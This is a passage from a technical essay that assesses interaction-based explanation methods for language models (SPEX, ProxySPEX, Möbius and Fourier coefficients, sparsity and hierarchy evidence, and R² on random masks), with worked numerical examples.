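On the problems with more than 1,000 inputs, 2,000 trees of depth three worked much better than the standard settings at every number of calls. A path of depth three contains only three pairs and one triple, so these trees cannot represent groups of more than three inputs. This limit doesn't matter for a test of pair scores, but it would matter for a prompt like the altered trolley problem, where the important interaction involved four inputs.

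### Interactions that greedy trees miss

Suppose the output for the film review were +1.5 with both words or neither, and −1.5 with only one of them. The pair would have the same Fourier coefficient as before, 1.5, but the coefficient of "never" would be zero. The average output would be zero with or without "never", and with or without "fails". No first split would reduce the error, which gives a greedy algorithm no basis for choosing these two words over any others in the prompt. *Estimation and Inference with Trees and Forests in High Dimensions* (2020) argues that greedy trees fail on this function, known as exclusive or, even with unlimited data.

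A tree might still split on one of the two words by accident, which makes the other useful for later splits. If each split used a random word out of 1,000, the first four splits on a path of depth five would include at least one of the two about 0.8% of the time, so this may sometimes happen in a model with thousands of trees. If five words have an effect only when all five are combined, the fifth becomes useful only after the path has split on the other four, which has a chance of about one in eight billion with random splits.

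Butler and colleagues tested boosted trees on artificial functions of this kind, each with ten random groups of five inputs and no smaller groups. The trees did poorly, although they had done well on functions that also included all the subgroups, which can have about 300 coefficients. The function with ten coefficients is far simpler by the usual measure of sparsity. SPEX does not rely on hierarchy, and ten groups of five are within the limits of its design.

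The masked outputs contain the necessary information. Tan and colleagues prove that the best possible tree, as opposed to a greedily built one, needs a number of samples that grows only with the logarithm of n, with or without hierarchy. But finding the best tree takes too much computation. They also cite research in which a small neural network learned the exclusive or of two inputs from a number of samples roughly proportional to n. For a pure group of k inputs, the corresponding number is about n^(k−1), or 10^12 samples for five words out of 1,000.

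A user can partly check for this problem by comparing the trees' predictions with the large model's outputs on new masks. If R² is low, the interactions in the trees may differ from the large model's, as Butler and colleagues warn. A high R² is less informative, because trees with an R² of 0.97 could still have missed a pure group of five that accounts for the remaining 3% of the variation.

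## Do only a few combinations really matter, and does a list of them explain the model?

SPEX and ProxySPEX assume sparsity, meaning that nearly all of the 2^n coefficients are close to zero. If this assumption is wrong for some prompt, the methods still return a list, but it omits much of what determines the output. Support for sparsity comes from a theorem and from measurements, most of them on small sets of words.

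### A theorem about sparsity

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a neural network has relatively few large Möbius coefficients if it meets three conditions. They measure each output relative to the output for the fully masked input, as f(S) − f(∅), and average this difference over all masked versions that keep the same number of inputs.

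- **Limited order:** no group larger than some order M has any effect.
- **Monotonicity:** the average output never falls as the number of kept inputs rises.
- **Gradual decline:** if the average output is u with m inputs kept, it is at least (m′/m)^p · u with a smaller number m′ kept, for some constant p. With p = 1, keeping half the inputs preserves at least half the average output. With p = 1.5, it preserves at least 35%.

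The proof first limits the sum of all coefficients of a given order, then turns this into a limit on their number. Let A be the sum for order k, and call a coefficient salient if its size is at least τ. Let η be the share of the coefficients' total size that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. Then

number of salient groups of order k ≤ |A| / (τ · |η|).

Suppose the pair coefficients add up to 1 and τ is 0.05. If they are all positive, η is 1 and at most 20 pairs can be salient. If they cancel almost completely, so that η is 0.01, the limit is 2,000. Under the three conditions, A grows at most like a power of n, with an exponent of p plus a correction. The number of possible groups grows roughly like n^k, so only a small share of high-order groups can be salient unless cancellation is extreme.

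Ren and colleagues think the conditions are common, because a well-trained classifier should still work when part of its input is hidden. They conclude that sparsity comes from the task, not the network's architecture.

Some simple functions don't meet the theorem's conditions. If a model can answer a question only with all three of its supporting facts, the average output with two facts is zero, which violates the third condition for every p. Yet this function has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient, so the conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary. The invented "never fails" numbers violate monotonicity, since keeping one word lowers the output by 2.5 on average and keeping both raises it by 1.

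### Tests on ten words

Ren and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. To limit the computation, they chose ten words per sentence as inputs, so each sentence has 1,024 coefficients. They counted a coefficient as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest one.

| Model | Sentences with monotonic output | Salient groups in these sentences | Salient groups in the others |
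|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 43 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 80 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 66 |

On average, between 3% and 8% of the coefficients were salient. Sentences that violated monotonicity had more salient coefficients, but still far fewer than all 1,024. The theorem's limits averaged between 184 and 293, roughly six times the actual counts. The condition on order hardly mattered, because M was nine, which excluded only the group of all ten words. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) found between 20 and 80 salient groups with the same 5% threshold.

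These are small fractions, but 29 to 80 groups is a long list for ten words. The tests also don't show how the list grows with the number of inputs, because every test used ten.

A threshold set relative to the largest coefficient can hide many small effects that add up. Suppose each of the 499,500 pairs of words in a 1,000-word prompt had a coefficient one thousandth the size of the largest. None would be salient, but if they all had the same sign, they would add up to about 500 times the largest coefficient. With random signs, they would still typically add up to about 0.7 times the largest. Ren and colleagues report that coefficients below the threshold shrank roughly exponentially in their networks. This makes such a build-up unlikely at ten inputs, but doesn't show whether it is also unlikely at 1,000.

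### Interactions during fine-tuning

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same research group, tracks interactions while a model is still learning. The researchers fine-tuned open models with three to eight billion parameters, training them further on examples of a particular task, such as recognising emotions in Reddit comments or answering legal questions. At several points during this training, they calculated which interactions affected the first token of the answer.

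Most of the interactions that disappeared did so within the first 1,000 training steps. They were mainly of high order, their positive and negative effects cancelled almost completely, and almost none of them occurred in a second model fine-tuned on the same data. The interactions that survived were mainly of low order, and the second model usually shared more than half of them, weighted by strength. Further training added many new high-order interactions, whose effects again cancelled, as the gap between training and test error widened. Predictions from the surviving interactions alone had lower test error than those from the vanished ones alone.

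If this is right, a short list of low-order interactions would contain most of what is reliable in a model. But Zhang and colleagues calculate interactions only among a small sample of words from each prompt. They say fewer than ten salient pieces of text are often enough to capture how a language model reaches its prediction. Ten words form only 45 of the 499,500 pairs in a 1,000-word prompt, and the method cannot detect interactions involving the other 990 words. The list is therefore short partly because so few words were selected. If they were selected by their single scores, the method could also miss words that matter only in combination, such as "fails".

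Zhang and colleagues reply that they need only how interactions are distributed over orders, and that a few salient words give a stable estimate of this. That is a reasonable defence of a study that compares stages of training, but it is less convincing for explaining a single answer, because the words left out may be the ones that matter.

The cancellation they report also weakens the theorem, because the theorem's limit rises as η gets smaller. The cancellation may also have little to do with patterns the model has learned. Suppose the model reacts oddly to one masked version that keeps only one word out of ten, shifting the output by 0.1. This changes 512 of the 1,024 Möbius coefficients by 0.1 each, half upwards and half downwards, and 466 of the 512 belong to groups of four or more words. Such a shift would look just like the high-order, cancelling interactions in the study. The researchers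 remove disturbances of up to 1% of the difference between the full and the fully masked output, but larger ones would remain.

### Sparse in one form, dense in another

The number of combinations that matter also depends on how one writes the function. The table shows the number of nonzero coefficients, counting the empty set, for three simple rules about ten inputs.

| Rule | Möbius coefficients | Fourier coefficients |
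|---|---|---|
| output is 1 if all ten are present | 1 | 1,024 |
| output is +1 if an even number are present, −1 otherwise | 1,024 | 1 |
| output is 1 if at least one is present | 1,023 | 1,024 |

The second rule is a parity. In the Möbius form, the coefficient of a group T is (−2)^|T|, so the group of all ten inputs has a coefficient of 1,024, even though the output stays between −1 and +1. Under the 5% rule, 386 groups would be salient. In the Fourier form, the same function has only one nonzero coefficient, which is 1.

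Ren and colleagues list parity among the exceptions to their theorem and argue that it is not typical of classification. That seems fair for ten inputs, since few questions depend on whether a text contains an odd or even number of certain words. But double negation is a small case of parity, which is why the pair "never" and "fails" has the largest Fourier coefficient in the invented example.

The third rule is probably more common in long prompts. It applies when a fact appears in ten passages and any one of them is enough for the answer. Neither form can express it as a short list, although anyone could state it in a sentence. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises the sky from any of several blue patches, and suggest treating such a rule as a single concept.

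Zhang and colleagues do this by allowing two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction has an effect only if all its inputs are present, and an OR interaction has an effect if at least one is. They split the output for each masked version into an AND part and an OR part, using an optimiser to choose the split that minimises the total size of all coefficients.

With ten words, there are now about 2,048 coefficients for 1,024 outputs, so many sets of coefficients fit equally well, and the method looks for a sparse one. The number of terms it finds therefore depends on both the model and the search. This number is still informative about the model, because reproducing 1,024 arbitrary outputs exactly would generally take about 1,024 terms. But the complete set of AND and OR terms reproduces the outputs of any function, so an exact match with the complete set is not evidence that the model uses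 these interactions.

Converting SPEX's Fourier coefficients into Möbius coefficients doesn't remove this dependence, because the search has to find the relevant coefficients first, and it would almost certainly miss those of the first rule.

### The evidence for hierarchy

ProxySPEX also relies on hierarchy. Butler and colleagues measure it with what they call the direct subset rate. Take the k groups with the largest Fourier coefficients. For each group, leave out one member at a time and check what share of the resulting subgroups are also among the k. The rate is the average of these shares, and the empty set counts as 1. Their example has four groups:

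| Group | Subgroups with one member fewer | Share in the list |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | none | 1 |
| {1} | empty set | 1 |
| {2} | empty set | 1 |
| {1, 3} | {1} and {3} | 1/2 |

The average is 3.5/4, or 7/8. On 20 samples from the film-review and image-caption tasks, the rate was consistently above 80%.

This number can be high even when the pairs have no hierarchy, because each individual input automatically scores 1 once the empty set is in the list. For example, a list of 200 groups could consist of the empty set, 159 single words and 40 pairs, with none of the words in the pairs appearing in the list by itself. The rate would still be 160/200 = 80%.

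A second measure in the same paper rules out this extreme case. It is the share of groups that can be built by adding one input at a time, with every intermediate group also in the list. Only 80% of the groups in the imaginary list would pass, whereas Butler and colleagues found nearly 100%. Their strictest measure, which requires all of a group's subgroups to be in the list, decreased somewhat for longer lists but still supported hierarchy. However, the captioned images have only 60 to 85 inputs, so a list of 200 groups can include every input on its own. Every pair then passes all three measures automatically, and only groups of three or more inputs test hierarchy.

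Butler and colleagues obtained the functions in this test by running SPEX until it reached an R² above 0.9. Because SPEX does not assume hierarchy, its search did not force this result. It does assume sparsity, however, so the rates describe functions that a sparse list already predicts well. They can't be used to tell whether the effects SPEX missed are also hierarchical.

The models were DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which generates text. The evidence for the Llama models is indirect. Boosted trees, which need hierarchy to find interactions, predicted the Llama models' outputs better than a sum of single effects did.

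Hierarchy also depends on the form. In the A-B-C example, the list of eight Fourier coefficients has a direct subset rate of 1, but the list with only the one Möbius coefficient has a rate of 0. Hierarchy in the Fourier form helps an algorithm search for interactions, but it doesn't show that A, B or C has any effect without the others.

The finding that about 200 coefficients are enough comes from the same two tasks. It means that 200 terms predict the outputs about as well as the trees do, not that they capture everything the large model does.

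### What random masks rarely test

Both SPEX and ProxySPEX measure faithfulness on random masks that give each input an even chance of being kept, and there is a good mathematical reason for this. If a surrogate includes only some of the Fourier coefficients, with their exact values, its R² over all masked versions equals its share of the sum of squared coefficients, excluding the coefficient of the empty set. In the invented "never fails" example, the coefficients are −0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 1.5 for the pair, so a surrogate with only the pair has an R² of 2.25/2.5 = 0.9. Butler and colleagues point out that a high R² on such masks therefore means that the surrogate has the large coefficients nearly right.

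However, a random mask of a long text removes about half its words, and nobody uses the model on such text. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 test masks per text. With a 1,000-word text, even the mask that removes the fewest words would typically leave only about 560, so the test includes nothing close to the full prompt, whose answer needs explaining.

Leaving a strong interaction out of a surrogate can therefore have little effect on its R². Suppose that 20 words each add 0.1 to the output, and that ten other words add 2 but only when all ten are present. In the full prompt, the 20 words together contribute 2 and the group of ten contributes another 2, so the group accounts for half of the total change. But only one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten words. Across random masks, the variance is 0.05 from the 20 single effects and about 0.004 from the group. A surrogate that lists the 20 words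 and omits the group would have an R² of about 0.93.

The removal test partly answers this objection because it starts from the full prompt, and SPEX and ProxySPEX both did well on it. A surrogate that had missed the group of ten would not predict that masking any one of those words lowers the output by 2, so another method might find a larger change.

The removal test has its own weakness, because it divides the change in output by the size of the original output. When the output is a log probability, the result is very large for confident answers. If masking lowers the probability of the model's original answer from 0.99 to 0.5, the log probability changes by 68 times its original size. If masking lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.1, the log probability changes by only 3.5 times its original size. A few confident answers could therefore dominate an average over many prompts.

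### Shapley values and negative R²

The negative R² of KernelSHAP on long reviews sounds like a failure of estimation, but even exact Shapley values can have a negative R².

If a rule outputs 1 only when all ten inputs are present, and 0 otherwise, each input has a Shapley value of 0.1. Adding these values to predict the output of a masked version with five inputs gives 0.5, but the actual output is 0. Over all 1,024 versions, the average squared error is 0.274, while the variance of the outputs is 0.00098. The R² is therefore about −280, even though the Shapley values have no estimation error.

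No other set of single scores would do well on this rule either. The best possible sum of single effects has an R² of only 0.01. It predicts almost zero everywhere, even for the full input, where the true output is 1 and the Shapley values correctly add up to 1.

The test is useful for someone who wants to know what happens when about half the text is missing, and it shows that Shapley values can be very misleading for that purpose. But it isn't a fair way to rank explanation methods in general. ProxySPEX's advantage over LASSO is a much better indication of what interactions add, because both methods try to predict the masked outputs.

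### Reading the list

Even if the 200 coefficients are accurate, a person still has to make sense of them. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to parse than single scores and call for better ways to display and process them. Their experiments, like those on SPEX, measure how well a surrogate predicts outputs and finds influential inputs, not whether a reader understands the model better afterwards.

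An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the difficulty even with few inputs. In the prompt, the New York Department of Health recommends certain masks "in all public", and the next word is "settings". For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the explanation displays more than 20 AND and OR interactions, with effects ranging from −0.76 to +1.78. One of them combines "New York", "Department", "KF94 masks" and "public". Most readers would say that "public" makes "settings" likely, but it is hard to know what to conclude from the other interactions.

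The groups also overlap. If a word appears in 12 of the 200 groups, no single entry gives its effect. In the Möbius form, the reader has to add up all 12 coefficients to find the effect of masking the word in the full prompt. In the Fourier form, masking it reverses the sign of all 12 terms. If another word is already masked, the effect changes. A computer can do these sums instantly, but a reader can't do them by looking at the list.

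An insurer's pair surfaces are much easier to use. The claim-frequency model of Krúpová and colleagues has four, and an actuary can plot each one and compare it with claims. The surfaces apply to every customer, and they are part of the model, so removing the surcharge for a combination of factors changes prices. The actuary also knows that the model contains no other interactions on the log scale. The 200 group scores, by contrast, apply to one prompt, and deleting one changes the surrogate but not the language model.

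The scores can still help an auditor decide what to test. Suppose a language model recommends rejecting a loan application, and the auditor suspects that the applicant's nationality played a part. The auditor can search the list for groups that contain the nationality, change the words in those groups, and run the model again. This takes only a few model calls and produces direct evidence. The synonym test on the altered trolley problem worked this way. But if nationality is not on the list, the model may still have used it, because the relevant interaction may be too small to be listed or undetectable with random masks.

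People don't always need to read the list. Butler and colleagues treat choosing which inputs to mask, or which attention heads to keep, as an optimisation problem that a standard solver can handle. For such purposes, the surrogate needs to lead to good choices, and a list of 200 terms is no harder to use than a list of ten.

A list would be more useful if the same interactions appeared in many different inputs. Ren and colleagues argue that they should, because a model with a different set of interactions for every input would need an enormous number in total. Their example is a network that recognises objects from 2,500 points in space, with the labelled parts of each object as inputs. For motorbikes, the light and the front wheel usually had a positive interaction, so one entry in the list described many examples, much as a pair surface does. But every motorbike in the data has the same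 labelled parts, whereas most prompts share no parts unless they follow a fixed template, as in the metaphor study.

Kang and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into SPEX's results. They also point out that the obvious alternative, asking the language model to explain its own answer, only produces more output with the same limitations. Anyone can at least check the predictions from a list of interactions by masking the words and running the model again.
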